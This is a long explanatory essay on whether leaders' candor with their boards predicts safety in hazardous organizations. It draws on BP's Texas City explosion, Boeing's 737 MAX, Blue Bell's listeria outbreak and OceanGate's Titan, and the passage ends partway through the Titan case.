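# Whether leaders' candor with their boards predicts safety in high-hazard organizations

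## Boards, executives and engineers in hazardous organizations

High-hazard organizations are companies and public bodies whose failures can kill many people at once. They include oil refineries, chemical works, mines, nuclear power stations and aircraft makers. After an accident, investigators often find that somebody inside the organization had known of the danger. Such findings have led to a general claim that organizations become less safe when executives lie to their directors and engineers or withhold bad news from them. If that is right, leaders' candor, meaning their readiness to pass on unwelcome facts in time for others to act, should predict safety.

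The claim is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it at board level. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, looked for studies of how boards affect safety for *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023), which it prepared for the country's nuclear regulator. It kept seven papers, none of which directly showed whether well-governed companies are safer.

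The question became prominent in artificial intelligence in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. OpenAI trains some of the most capable AI models, so people outside the company had reason to ask whether a lack of candor with the board also put them in danger.

### What directors do, and how they find things out

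A board of directors is a small group with final authority over a business. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect it. According to O'Hare (2019), in *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors*, directors choose the chief executive, set that person's pay, judge the results, approve strategy, and supervise the accounts and legal compliance. The executives manage the business from day to day and carry out the board's policies.

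A few directors are also executives of the company. An outside director has no job there and is typically a senior or retired executive from another firm, a former government official or a university dean. American stock exchanges require a majority of "independent" directors, who have no employment or other material tie to the company, on the theory that directors can more easily judge a chief executive who is not their boss. Most public companies exceed this requirement. In the surveys from 2016 and 2017 that O'Hare cites, a typical board had eight to eleven members, independent directors held about 85 percent of the seats at large companies, and the chief executive was often the only employee on the board.

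Independence of this kind leaves directors knowing less about the company. They do not walk the plant or sit in on engineering reviews. O'Hare identifies their primary source of information as the package of documents that executives prepare for them before each meeting. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, whose corporate statute does not require executives to inform the board. O'Hare reads the Delaware cases as imposing a duty to disclose only in narrow situations, such as when an executive deals with the company for personal gain.

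In 2005 an explosion at a Texas City refinery owned by the oil company BP killed 15 people. BP then set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine how it oversaw safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that the board delegated all executive authority to the group chief executive. A committee of outside directors monitored safety, largely by reading reports that management wrote. Managers combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up, and by the level of the refining division nobody presented any refinery's figures separately. Directors in such a structure can read everything that reaches them and still not learn that one plant is in trouble, even if nobody lies to them.

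Adding more outsiders does not obviously help. Mitchell, in *Structural Holes, CEOs, and Informational Monopolies*, argues that a chief executive's power grows along with the board's independence. When the chief executive is the only insider on the board, no other director can contradict the chief executive's account from personal knowledge. Mitchell also asks whether managers a level or two further down might manipulate both the board and the chief executive, who can be kept uninformed too.

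An article in the governance magazine Board Agenda (2017) argues that outside directors are useful because they know less than managers do, since directors who already had all the managers' information would have no important questions left to ask. This is a fair point about detail. But a question is only as useful as its answer, and the person answering is usually the executive the board is supposed to be checking. Directors who know less themselves depend more on that executive's candor.

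### High hazards and the two kinds of safety

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) to guide senior leaders in dangerous industries. It covers any organization whose processes or substances could seriously endanger multiple people or the environment, on or off the site. One of its examples is the 2001 explosion at a fertilizer factory near Toulouse, which killed 31 people, injured more than 2,500 and broke windows three kilometers away.

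Hazardous organizations have two safety problems, and people can easily mistake success with one for success with the other. Occupational safety (the Baker panel mostly calls it personal safety) means preventing injuries to individuals, such as those from slips, falls, strains, electric shocks and car accidents. The hazard is close to the worker, and the remedies are fairly simple, such as training, machine guards and protective equipment. Process safety means preventing rare, large failures of the whole system, such as fires, explosions and toxic releases. It depends on sound design, inspection for corrosion and metal fatigue, working alarms, pressure relief, and care when changing equipment or procedures.

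BP's Texas City refinery had a good record on personal safety when its process safety failed. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), operators restarting a unit on March 23, 2005 pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. The level indicator showed the liquid falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid then shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely, and the vapor caught fire. The refinery's injury rate before that day was very low, but 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years. The rate barely reflected those deaths because BP's formula gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury.

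The Baker panel concluded that BP's injury rates were "not predictive of process safety performance" at any of the five refineries, and that BP had taken falling rates as a sign that all was well. The panel believed that most personal and process safety accidents stem from deficient management systems, so a badly run company might well do poorly on both kinds of safety. But it denied that a good system for preventing injuries guarantees a good system for preventing explosions.

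Injuries are common enough to count every month, and American companies report them at a standard rate per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Disastrous explosions are too rare to track this way. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of one each year will get through a decade without one about 99 percent of the time, and a plant with a 1 in 100 chance will do so about 90 percent of the time. Although the second plant is ten times as dangerous, a director can learn almost nothing from ten years without an explosion about which of the two the company owns.

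The OECD guidance therefore praises "high reliability" organizations, which run almost without error for long periods, for what it calls a chronic sense of unease. They do not treat a decade without accidents as proof that they are safe. They stop to investigate weak warning signs, and they tolerate many more false alarms than most process companies would. A company can work this way only if people keep reporting small pieces of bad news to their superiors.

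It also means that a study linking honest leadership to fewer cuts and falls is about occupational safety. Applying its result to explosions and crashes requires a further argument.

### The chain from engineer to director

For candor with the board to prevent an accident, several things have to happen in order. Engineers detect a danger, executives hear of it, directors are told, directors act, and the action comes in time to avoid the harm. Suppose a company stores liquid ammonia in a steel tank above a town, and a weld in the tank has begun to crack. The chain can break at any link:

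- *Detection.* The plant manager has postponed this year's inspection to save money, and nobody knows about the crack.
- *Executives hear.* An inspector finds the crack, but the plant's monthly report folds it into a total of 212 open maintenance items, and head office sees only the total.
- *Directors are told.* The chief executive knows about the crack and tells the board that the tank passed its last legally required inspection. This is true. The crack appeared afterwards.
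- *Directors act.* The chief executive describes the crack in full, and the directors, who have promised shareholders a dividend, ask for another study.
- *Harm is avoided.* The directors order the company to empty the tank at once, and the weld gives way while the crew is waiting for tanker trucks.

The town suffers the same disaster in each case, but only the chief executive who mentioned the passed inspection was less than candid with the board. An investigator who knew only that the tank had burst could not tell which link had failed.

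The value of candor depends on the other links in the chain. The probability that the whole chain works is the product of the five links' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links having held. If four links each hold 90 percent of the time and an evasive chief executive passes bad news to the board only half the time, the chain works about 33 percent of the time. With a chief executive who reports bad news 90 percent of the time, the figure rises to 59 percent. But if timid directors act on only one warning in five, the same improvement in candor raises the figure from about 7 percent to 13 percent. These numbers are invented, but whatever the other probabilities, candor adds little safety when the board rarely acts on warnings.

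An executive who hears of the crack can have it repaired, and most dangers presumably end that way without reaching the board. Directors matter when the executive will not act, or when the repair needs money or a shutdown that only they can approve. Executives can also mislead the engineers. If they falsely assure them that money for a new tank is coming, the engineers may stop pressing for a cheaper repair.

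Claims Journal (2007) reported a speech by Carolyn Merritt, then head of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), who said that BP's executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits and information about risk. These are different failures. If the audits never reached them, information was lost on the way up, whether or not anyone intended it. More candor would not have helped if they received the audits and did nothing. The CSB investigation found problems at more than one point. Some workers at Texas City feared retaliation for reporting safety problems. But in 2002 BP engineers had recognized the danger of the vent stack and proposed connecting it to a flare, and the company chose a less expensive option.

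### Three readings of "predicts"

Suppose that dishonest leadership and accidents do turn up together more often than chance would allow. That could mean several things.

On the most modest reading, dishonesty is a warning sign of accidents, whether or not it causes them. Somebody who learns that a chief executive has misled the board should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident. Such a sign, if reliable, is useful to a director or an insurer deciding how much to worry.

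The stronger, causal reading is that concealment itself produces accidents, because the people who would have prevented them don't learn of the hazards. If this is right, requiring candor by law or dismissing evasive executives should make the organization safer.

A third factor, most obviously financial pressure, may instead produce both dishonesty and poor safety. The CSB reported that BP set budget-cut targets of 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005, while much of the Texas City refinery was in disrepair, and it named cost-cutting and production pressure among the factors that had damaged process safety there. A manager under such orders has less money for maintenance and more reason to keep quiet about the results. With the same budget, the pipes would keep corroding even under an honest manager. Dishonesty would still be a good warning sign, but punishing it would not relieve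 the financial pressure behind the safety problems.

To show that dishonesty is a warning sign, a researcher has to measure candor before any accidents happen, both in companies that go on to have them and in companies that stay safe. If eight in ten companies that had disasters concealed problems, but so did eight in ten that had none, concealment would not predict disaster. HSE reviewed ten major failures, including Texas City, and found similar faults in the companies' boardrooms, including a dislike of bad news. It cautioned that other companies may well have the same faults, and that a disaster exposes a board to scrutiny that most boards never receive.

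To show that candor affects safety, researchers need a change in candor that is unrelated to how dangerous the company already was, such as one caused by a new law. If a government forces some companies to disclose more and leaves similar companies alone, researchers can compare how accident rates change in the two groups, a method known as difference-in-differences. Within a single case, the best evidence is how the directors responded when they heard of other dangers. A board that had closed plants over less serious warnings would probably also have acted on the warning it never received.

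Financial pressure on a company could explain a link between its leaders' candor and its safety. Researchers can test this by comparing companies under similar pressure whose leaders differ in candor. If the companies with candid leaders have no fewer accidents, pressure is the more likely explanation. Matching the companies on the condition of their equipment as well may hide a real effect of candor, since concealment could do harm by letting equipment decay unnoticed.

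Poor safety may even cause dishonesty, rather than result from it, because the head of a decrepit plant has more to hide than the head of a well-kept one. The only way to tell is to find out whether the evasions began before or after the plant deteriorated.

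## What counts as candor with a board

Leaders are candid when they share the material facts they know, including unwelcome ones, with people entitled to them, in time for those people to act. Directors are entitled to know that the company's ammonia tank has cracked, but a reporter who calls the plant usually isn't. If nobody has told the chief executive about the crack, her silence is not a lack of candor. If she knows about it but waits until the tank bursts to tell the directors, she has not been candid, even if she then tells them everything.

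"Material" is the hardest word to define, since no board wants to hear about every leaking valve. In *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, a Delaware Supreme Court case about the merger of two advisory firms, Towers Watson and Willis, Valihura (2020) wrote for the majority that information is material to a board if it is "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" in making decisions. Shareholders of Towers had sued its chief executive, John Haley, who negotiated the merger. They alleged that he did not tell his board that an investor in Willis had shown him a proposal that could bring him more than $140 million in equity pay over three years at the merged company, compared with at most about $24 million over his last three years at Towers.

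The lower court dismissed the claim, reasoning that the directors already knew Haley would run a larger company and earn more, and that the document was only a proposal. The Supreme Court revived it, holding that the shareholders had plausibly argued that directors would have wanted to know the size of the offer before letting him renegotiate the terms. There had been no trial, and the court did not find that Haley had done anything wrong. The same reasoning applies to physical hazards. Directors who know that a tank is old may not know that it has cracked, so an executive cannot excuse silence about the crack by saying that they knew the tank's age.

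### Five ways a board goes uninformed

Directors can fail to learn of the cracked tank in at least five ways, and a different remedy suits each.

| | What the directors hear | What the chief executive knows and intends | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The tank has no cracks." | She knows of the crack and means to deceive them. | Checks against inspection records; penalties for lying |
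| Selective disclosure | "The tank passed its last required inspection." | She knows of the crack and wants them to think the tank is sound. | Direct access to the inspector |
| Silence where nobody asked | Nothing | She knows of the crack. She may be hiding it, hoping to fix it first, or treating it as her own business. | A rule that executives must report certain hazards unasked |
| Sincere over-optimism | "There is a small flaw, but it will hold until spring." | She knows of the crack and wrongly believes that it is harmless. | A second opinion from an engineer who does not work for her |
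| Structural secrecy | "The plant has 212 open maintenance items." | She does not know of the crack, and nobody means to hide it. | Reports that list serious hazards separately |

Delaware courts use a similar division for a board's own duty of disclosure, which directors can breach by making a false statement, omitting a material fact, or disclosing part of the truth in a misleading way. Selective disclosure is the hardest of these to catch because each statement is true, so a director needs another source to learn what was left out.

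Leaders' motives vary most when they stay silent. O'Hare suggests that well-meaning officers may put off bad news hoping things will improve, while some chief executives see the board as an obstacle and withhold information so that it cannot interfere. Others may not realize they should speak. In one survey she cites, more than 42 percent of responding public companies said their lawyers gave senior officers no advice about their duties to the company. A clear reporting rule would probably do more to help officers who are hesitant or unaware of their duties than to restrain a chief executive protecting her power.

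A chief executive who is sincerely over-optimistic can still fail to be candid. If she passes on an inspector's report and adds that she finds it alarmist, she has been candid, even if she turns out to be wrong. But if she leaves the report out for that reason, she has withheld a material fact, since directors would want to know that the inspector disagrees with her.

The term "structural secrecy" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. BP created this kind of secrecy by combining its refineries' safety figures, and punishing liars would not have changed that. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) lists "epistemic blind spots", "risk denial" and "structural impediment" among the information failures that can lead to disaster. If everyone in the company has the same blind spot, nobody can tell the board about the problem, and the remedy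 is better inspection.

### Candor and other kinds of honesty

Researchers who study honest leadership have mostly measured behavioral integrity, the match that subordinates perceive between a leader's words and deeds, rather than candor with a board. Later work compares behavioral integrity with injury rates. A mine manager who tells his crews that output comes first, and then always puts output first, has high behavioral integrity even if he tells his directors nothing about the roof supports. Another manager may report every hazard to the board, but his crews would rate his integrity low if he kept promising them equipment that the directors refuse to buy.

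Candor with a board differs from public transparency because the audience is different. Open Casebook's *Duty of Candor* (2025) distinguishes the duty of directors and officers to be candid with one another from their duty to shareholders. The duty to shareholders arises mostly when directors and officers ask them to act, for example to approve a merger. Information is material to shareholders if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. A company repairing a weakness that saboteurs could exploit has good reason to tell its directors but not the public. A company may also publish a long annual safety report while its directors don't know that one of its plants is unsafe.

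A leader's general honesty is also a poor guide to candor with the board. Someone who never lies may still put off an awkward meeting because he dreads it, while a habitual liar may tell the board everything because an internal auditor would expose him if he didn't. If a chief executive is caught lying about his university degree, the board has reason to check what he tells it, but the lie doesn't establish what he has withheld.

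### Four hard cases

Suppose an inspector reports a possible crack, and the chief executive orders a second scan before telling the board. Waiting for the result is reasonable if the scan takes an afternoon, but harder to justify if it takes three weeks and the board meets in one. According to O'Hare, the board of a typical large public company meets eight times a year, or about every six weeks. If the chief executive says nothing at this meeting, directors may not hear the news until the next one, seven weeks after she did. She could call them before then, but it would be better to tell them now that an inspector suspects a crack and that a second scan is under way, which is already a material fact. Early reports do have a drawback, and O'Hare quotes a warning that executives who send directors too much between meetings risk becoming the boy who cried wolf. How long the chief executive may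 wait depends on how bad the outcome could be and on whether directors could do anything useful in the meantime, such as having a tank above a town emptied.

Now suppose she puts the warning on page 312 of a 400-page board pack. O'Hare gives 200 to 300 pages as typical, so this pack is long but plausible. At two minutes a page, a director would need more than 13 hours to read it. *Generative organizational culture*, from DORA, a Google research program on software teams, lists three marks of good information proposed by Ron Westrum, a sociologist who studied accidents in aviation and healthcare. Good information answers the questions the receiver needs answered, is timely, and comes in a form the receiver can use effectively. A warning on page 312 fails on the last point. If the chief executive chose the page so that directors would miss it, she is practicing selective disclosure. If her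 staff followed last quarter's template, the cause looks more like structural secrecy, although she knew about the crack and should have pointed it out. To help tell which happened, one could check where in the pack she put good news of similar importance.

In another company, the directors ask only what the tank will cost to maintain this year, and the chief executive gives them the right figure. If she knows about the crack, she still lacks candor, because candor does not depend on being asked. The directors deserve some blame, and O'Hare notes that boards are not very good at asking for information, but they can hardly ask about a crack they have no reason to suspect. If the figure is low because she has postponed the repair, her silence is worse. It becomes selective disclosure, because her true answer suggests that the tank is sound.

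The last chief executive tells the board everything she knows, but she knows little because her deputies have learned that people who bring her problems lose their bonuses. By the definition, she is candid about the crack because she doesn't know it exists. That result is uncomfortable, but her fault lies in how she treats her deputies. She does lack candor if she knows they are afraid of her and doesn't tell the board, because directors who rely on her reports would want to know that bad news does not reach her. NYU Stern, New York University's business school, describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which employees who felt powerless tended to keep quiet. The effect was significantly smaller when they saw their supervisor as open to input.

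### Why bad news thins as it rises

People are reluctant to deliver bad news even to strangers who have no power over them. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment in which the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated this. While each of 36 people worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and said that an absent participant should call home for good news or, in other cases, bad news. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing the absent participant arrived. Thirty-five of the 36 told the actor that there was a message. When the news was good, 82 percent of them also said so, but when it was bad, only 26 percent did, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

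In a 1972 variation on the experiment, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague had each participant sit in a waiting room with two actors. After the actors left, the participant learned of a call with good or bad news for one of them. When that actor returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other actor returned, 85 percent mentioned the call and said whether the news was good or bad. If companies work the same way, bad news will spread easily among colleagues but not reach the person it most concerns. In *Sounds of Silence*, Milliken imagines a firm where all the staff can see that the chief executive is wearing no clothes and discuss it behind closed doors, but hardly anyone dares to mention it in public.

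Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and the listener could not fire anyone. An engineer who finds a crack has stronger reasons both to speak and to keep quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business degrees. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up, and 34 recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common subject was the performance of a colleague or superior, and 35 percent mentioned problems with the organization's processes or performance. Their most common fears were being labeled negatively and damaging relationships they valued. A single occasion was enough to be counted, and the volunteers knew the study's subject in advance, so 34 out of 40 does not mean that most concerns go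 unspoken.

Studies reviewed by Milliken and colleagues found that subordinates play down negative information when they report to superiors. Those who want promotion and distrust their boss seem to do it most, although the evidence is inconsistent. Bisel and his co-authors call this the hierarchical mum effect, a term that covers equivocation as well as silence. An inspector's "cracked weld" can become an "indication" in the plant manager's report and "inspection follow-up" at head office without anyone writing anything false.

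The British sociologist Barry Turner examined public inquiries into three disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), and developed his argument further in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*. One of the three disasters was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal-mining waste slid onto a village school in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The organizations responsible for the mine had shared a belief that such heaps posed no danger.

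Turner called the years before a disaster its incubation period. Events that contradict the accepted beliefs about a hazard accumulate, and people overlook or misread them until some trigger exposes them all at once. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out four reasons that he gave for this:

- People hold rigid beliefs, attend to a "decoy" problem that obscures a bigger one, and disregard complaints from outsiders.
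- They have trouble handling information in complex situations, and strangers on the site add to the confusion.
- They break safety rules without noticing, sometimes because the rules are unfamiliar or out of date.
- They are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger as it emerges.

A disaster can incubate without anyone lying. While everyone misreads the danger, even a candid chief executive has nothing to report. Candor becomes useful once somebody understands what is happening, and because incubation can take years, there may still be plenty of time to act. Turner also observed that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognize. An executive who has persuaded everyone that waste heaps are not the board's concern will rarely need to conceal anything about them.

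Westrum classified organizations by what they do with unwelcome information. In organizations he called pathological, people use information against each other in power struggles and punish messengers. In bureaucratic organizations, people keep to the standard channels and neglect messengers. In generative organizations, which focus on the mission, people get information to whoever needs it. He argued that leaders largely determine which type an organization becomes, because staff learn what their leaders reward.

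Westrum's classification describes the frightened deputies well but is weaker as evidence about safety. Westrum had many case studies but acknowledged that systematic tests were rare. The classification can also become circular. If an investigator calls a company pathological because it buried a warning, the label cannot explain why it did so.

### How anyone could measure candor

Ideally, researchers would list every hazard that the chief executive knew about and that was serious enough for the board, then calculate the share that the directors heard about in time. If she knew of 20 such hazards and they heard about 15 in time, her candor rate would be 75 percent. Outsiders can rarely compile such a list, especially for a company that has had no accident, so researchers rely on partial evidence.

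Testimony is the most familiar kind of evidence about candor. After a scandal, O'Hare writes, the board's response is almost always "We didn't know." This is sometimes true, but directors who knew and did nothing also have a strong reason to say it. Barclift's *Senior Corporate Officers and the Duty of Candor* opens with an investigation of the telephone company WorldCom. The investigators "found no evidence" that directors other than Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, and Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, knew of the improper accounting. This is weaker than evidence that the other directors did not know. Testimony also comes mostly from companies that have already failed.

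Comparing board minutes with internal records is a better way to measure candor, because both were written before anyone knew the outcome. In the Towers case, plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit had obtained emails and depositions, and Haley had testified that he understood he could earn more than $165 million under the proposal. Few researchers get such access without litigation. The records are also incomplete evidence. Minutes are usually brief, and they omit what a chief executive told a director privately. An email in the chief executive's inbox does not prove that she read it.

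Staff surveys can reach thousands of people before anything goes wrong. *Can we talk?* (2021) surveyed employees of a large healthcare organization over three weeks about withholding bad news from their supervisors. Such surveys can show whether bad news is likely to reach executives, but few employees know what executives then tell the board. The most frightened employees may also hide their fear from researchers. Two of the 40 people Milliken and colleagues interviewed asked not to be recorded, even though they had been promised confidentiality.

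Accounting restatements, which correct published accounts, are a weak measure of candor with a board, although they are public, dated and available for thousands of companies. Many correct honest mistakes, and a deception that nobody discovers never produces one. When a restatement does reveal a lie, the lie deceived investors, and the directors may have known about it. The lie is also usually about money, and a company can keep accurate accounts for decades while its directors hear nothing about the condition of its tanks.

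## Disasters in which directors were not told of the danger

Lawsuits and official inquiries opened companies' internal records after the 2011 meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a 2015 listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346, and the 2023 implosion of OceanGate's Titan submersible that killed five.

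The four accounts are not equally reliable. The accounts of Boeing and Blue Bell come from Delaware court opinions on directors' requests to dismiss shareholder lawsuits. At that stage, a judge assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true. These allegations were never tested at trial. The account of the Titan comes from government investigators, who could not question the chief executive because he died in the submersible. Japanese courts tried the facts about Fukushima several times and reached different conclusions.

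### Boeing's 737 MAX

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), an opinion of Delaware's Court of Chancery, sets out the shareholders' account. Their account is better supported than a bare accusation, because they had first used a Delaware law to obtain more than 44,000 company documents. But Zurn, the judge, inferred that any evidence in the directors' favor that was missing from those documents did not exist. The parties later settled for $237.5 million without a trial.

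Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, when Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient rival. According to three people who were present, no director asked whether it was safe to put larger engines on the existing 737. The new engines sat differently on the wings and tended to tilt the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor on the outside of the plane indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor, with no second one to check it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, received more than 216 reports of these sensors failing between 2004 and 2019.

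In 2013 Boeing engineers proposed a feature that would detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single failed sensor. An internal analysis found that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but Boeing assumed that pilots would need only four.

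According to the complaint, none of this reached the directors. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and employees' safety concerns went to a review group of mid-level managers that had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 factory told the head of the program that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Some concerns like his reached senior executives, but none reached the board.

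Directors did hear about a workplace safety program called Go4Zero. In March 2019, after both crashes, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, included safety figures in his monthly report for the first time. These were lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses, which measure occupational safety, so directors could not have learned about MCAS from them.

The period between the two crashes is the clearest test of whether candor would have mattered, because Boeing's executives knew by then what had gone wrong in the first crash and the planes were still flying.

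| Date | Events and what executives knew | What directors heard |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people. | Nothing from management for a week. |
| Early November | Boeing starts revising MCAS. The FAA issues an emergency order about the sensor. | In a half-page email, Muilenburg writes that he believes the fleet is safe. He does not mention MCAS. |
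| November 12–13 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS. | Muilenburg calls the report false and blames the Lion Air crew. |
| November 23 | Boeing is planning a software update. | Muilenburg and two other executives hold an optional call. Nobody keeps minutes. |
| December 16–17 | Work on the update continues. | At a regular meeting, the board allots five minutes to a legal memo that covers the crash among other matters. |
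| January–February 2019 | The Justice Department is investigating whether Boeing deceived the FAA. | Muilenburg describes the update as an "enhancement." The board decides to delay any investigation of its own. |
| March 10 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people. | Two days later, Muilenburg attributes other countries' groundings to political pressure. |

Muilenburg's talking points for the November call, however, explained MCAS and the part bad sensor data had played in the crash, and described the planned update. If he followed them, the directors who joined the call learned the basic mechanism less than four weeks after the accident. The shareholders' lawyer objected that the document was only a draft and that nobody had shown that Muilenburg read it out.

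The talking points also reported that the acting head of the FAA considered the plane safe. But the FAA had estimated that, without a correction to MCAS, the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing agreed in its own assessment. According to the complaint, management did not brief the board on this risk. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one more crash in the 132 days before the Ethiopian accident was 11 to 17 percent. Directors who heard only that an update would "further improve" safety could not have known the risk was so high.

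David Calhoun, the board's lead director, told newspapers that management had notified the directors immediately after the Lion Air crash and that they had met "very, very quickly." He said they had helped evaluate the risk and had considered grounding the plane before concluding that the accident was an anomaly. After the second crash, he said, they met within 24 hours and recommended a grounding. Zurn, accepting the complaint's allegations, treated all of these statements as false. The first email came a week after the Lion Air crash and the first call after more than three weeks. No minutes or agenda from November to March mentioned grounding, and the board discussed it with management only after the FAA had grounded the plane.

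If Calhoun's defense were true, it would also weaken the case for candor, because a board that had weighed the full risk and still left the plane in service would not have needed more information. But if the board had weighed only Muilenburg's assurances, more candor might have changed its decision.

To save the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight, the directors would probably have had to press for a grounding. The software update was not ready, and management did not expect the FAA to require it until April. More advice to pilots might not have helped, because the Ethiopian crew followed Boeing's emergency procedures and still could not regain control. Muilenburg eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported a grounding soon after the first crash. The admission is important, but he made it with hindsight, and a chief executive has reason to blame poor information rather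 than his own judgment.

It is much less certain that these directors would have pressed for it. The FAA had the same estimate and let the plane fly until March 13. By February the directors had read press reports blaming MCAS, but they chose to wait for regulators to finish before investigating. After the Lion Air crash, one former lead director wrote to Muilenburg mainly about bad press and deliveries. In November 2019, eight months after the second crash, Calhoun was still saying publicly that Muilenburg had "done everything right."

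Another director, Arthur Collins, did ask questions. He sent Muilenburg the news about MCAS in November 2018 and wrote that he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. Five days after the second crash, he proposed a full board meeting on quality. He reminded Calhoun that every board meeting at Medtronic, where they had both been directors, had begun with product safety. In April the Boeing board spent two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX and created a safety committee, but only one director attended more than half of the committee's 18 fact-finding sessions. If Collins had known the FAA's estimate in November, he might well have demanded a serious discussion of grounding the plane, but it is hard to say whether the other directors would have agreed to act.

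### Blue Bell's listeria tests

Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, described the simpler danger of listeria, a bacterium that can grow in food factories and kill people who eat contaminated food. Blue Bell, the company in the case, made only ice cream, in three plants, so food safety was central to its business. Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, was deciding whether a shareholder's lawsuit could go ahead, and no court had tried the facts he relied on.

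Paul Kruse, the chief executive, and Greg Bridges, the head of operations, had years of warning. Between 2009 and 2013, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found poor sanitation at the plants, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

Its board met during this period, but the minutes do not mention listeria. An outside laboratory reported positive results from the Oklahoma plant on January 20 and 24, 2014, but the minutes of the board's January 29 meeting do not mention them. In April, more tests came back positive, and three found another group of bacteria at levels far above the legal limit. The April minutes record a brief discussion of two plants and "a good report" from the Texas environmental regulator. In September, Bridges told the directors that a sanitation audit had gone well.

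The board therefore heard good news about safety but apparently did not hear about the positive tests. This could be selective disclosure, but the minutes cannot show what Kruse and Bridges intended. They may have regarded the tests as a routine matter for the plants. Someone could also have mentioned listeria without anyone writing it down. At this stage of the case, Strine had to draw inferences in the shareholder's favor.

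The board had also done little to find out. On the facts alleged, it had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report on it. The lower court had dismissed the claim, partly because Kruse and Bridges regularly reported to the board on operations, including audits. Strine concluded that such reports did not amount to a board-level system for monitoring food safety.

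An informed board could have closed the contaminated lines, hired outside specialists to clean them, and held back ice cream until tests came back negative. None of this required new technology or a regulator's permission. The company eventually stopped production at all three plants, and a board that heard about the January 2014 results could have ordered a shutdown more than a year earlier.

That might still not have saved all three people. The January results came from the Oklahoma plant, but investigators traced the outbreak to the Texas plant as well, which would have kept running if directors had closed only the Oklahoma one. Without knowing when the fatal ice cream was made, nobody can say how early the board would have had to act to prevent the deaths.

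The directors did little once they were told of the danger. On February 25, 2015, two days after a limited recall, Bridges told them that the FDA, the federal food regulator, was working with Texas inspectors and that more information was coming. The board left the response to management and did not schedule emergency meetings. Two days after a second recall, it passed a resolution supporting Kruse and his staff. The three people who died had probably eaten the ice cream before the February 25 meeting, since health officials connected infections in Kansas to Blue Bell in early March, so a stronger response would have come too late for them. Still, the board's weak response suggests how it might have treated an earlier warning.

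Many directors also had close ties to Kruse's family, which had run the company for most of its history. Strine concluded that directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes might be unable to decide impartially whether to sue him. In 2016, after the outbreak, the board voted to remove Kruse as chairman, then reversed itself when he threatened to resign as chief executive. The directors gave way to him even after three deaths, so they might not have closed his plants over a laboratory report.

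### OceanGate's Titan

OceanGate charged customers up to $250,000 to visit the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon fiber hull, an unusual material for such depths. On June 18, 2023, the hull failed about 3,300 meters down, instantly killing five people, including Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive, who was piloting. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), the deaths were preventable, and the main cause was OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice. Good Morning America reported that the National Transportation Safety Board reached similar findings.

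Rush had heard many warnings. In January 2018 his director of marine operations inspected the first Titan hull and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The two men argued about the hull for two hours the next day, and Rush fired him within the week. The former employee filed a complaint with federal workplace safety officials, who were overwhelmed with cases and never started an investigation. OceanGate sued him, and he eventually withdrew the complaint. That spring more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow industry safety practices, and a draft reached Rush.

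In 2019 OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic because the submersible's hull was flexing too much. An inspection soon found a large crack, and the company later scrapped the hull, but Rush also fired the engineer. OceanGate told customers that it had canceled that year's expedition because of a problem with the support ship, and did not mention the crack. It then built a second carbon-fiber hull.

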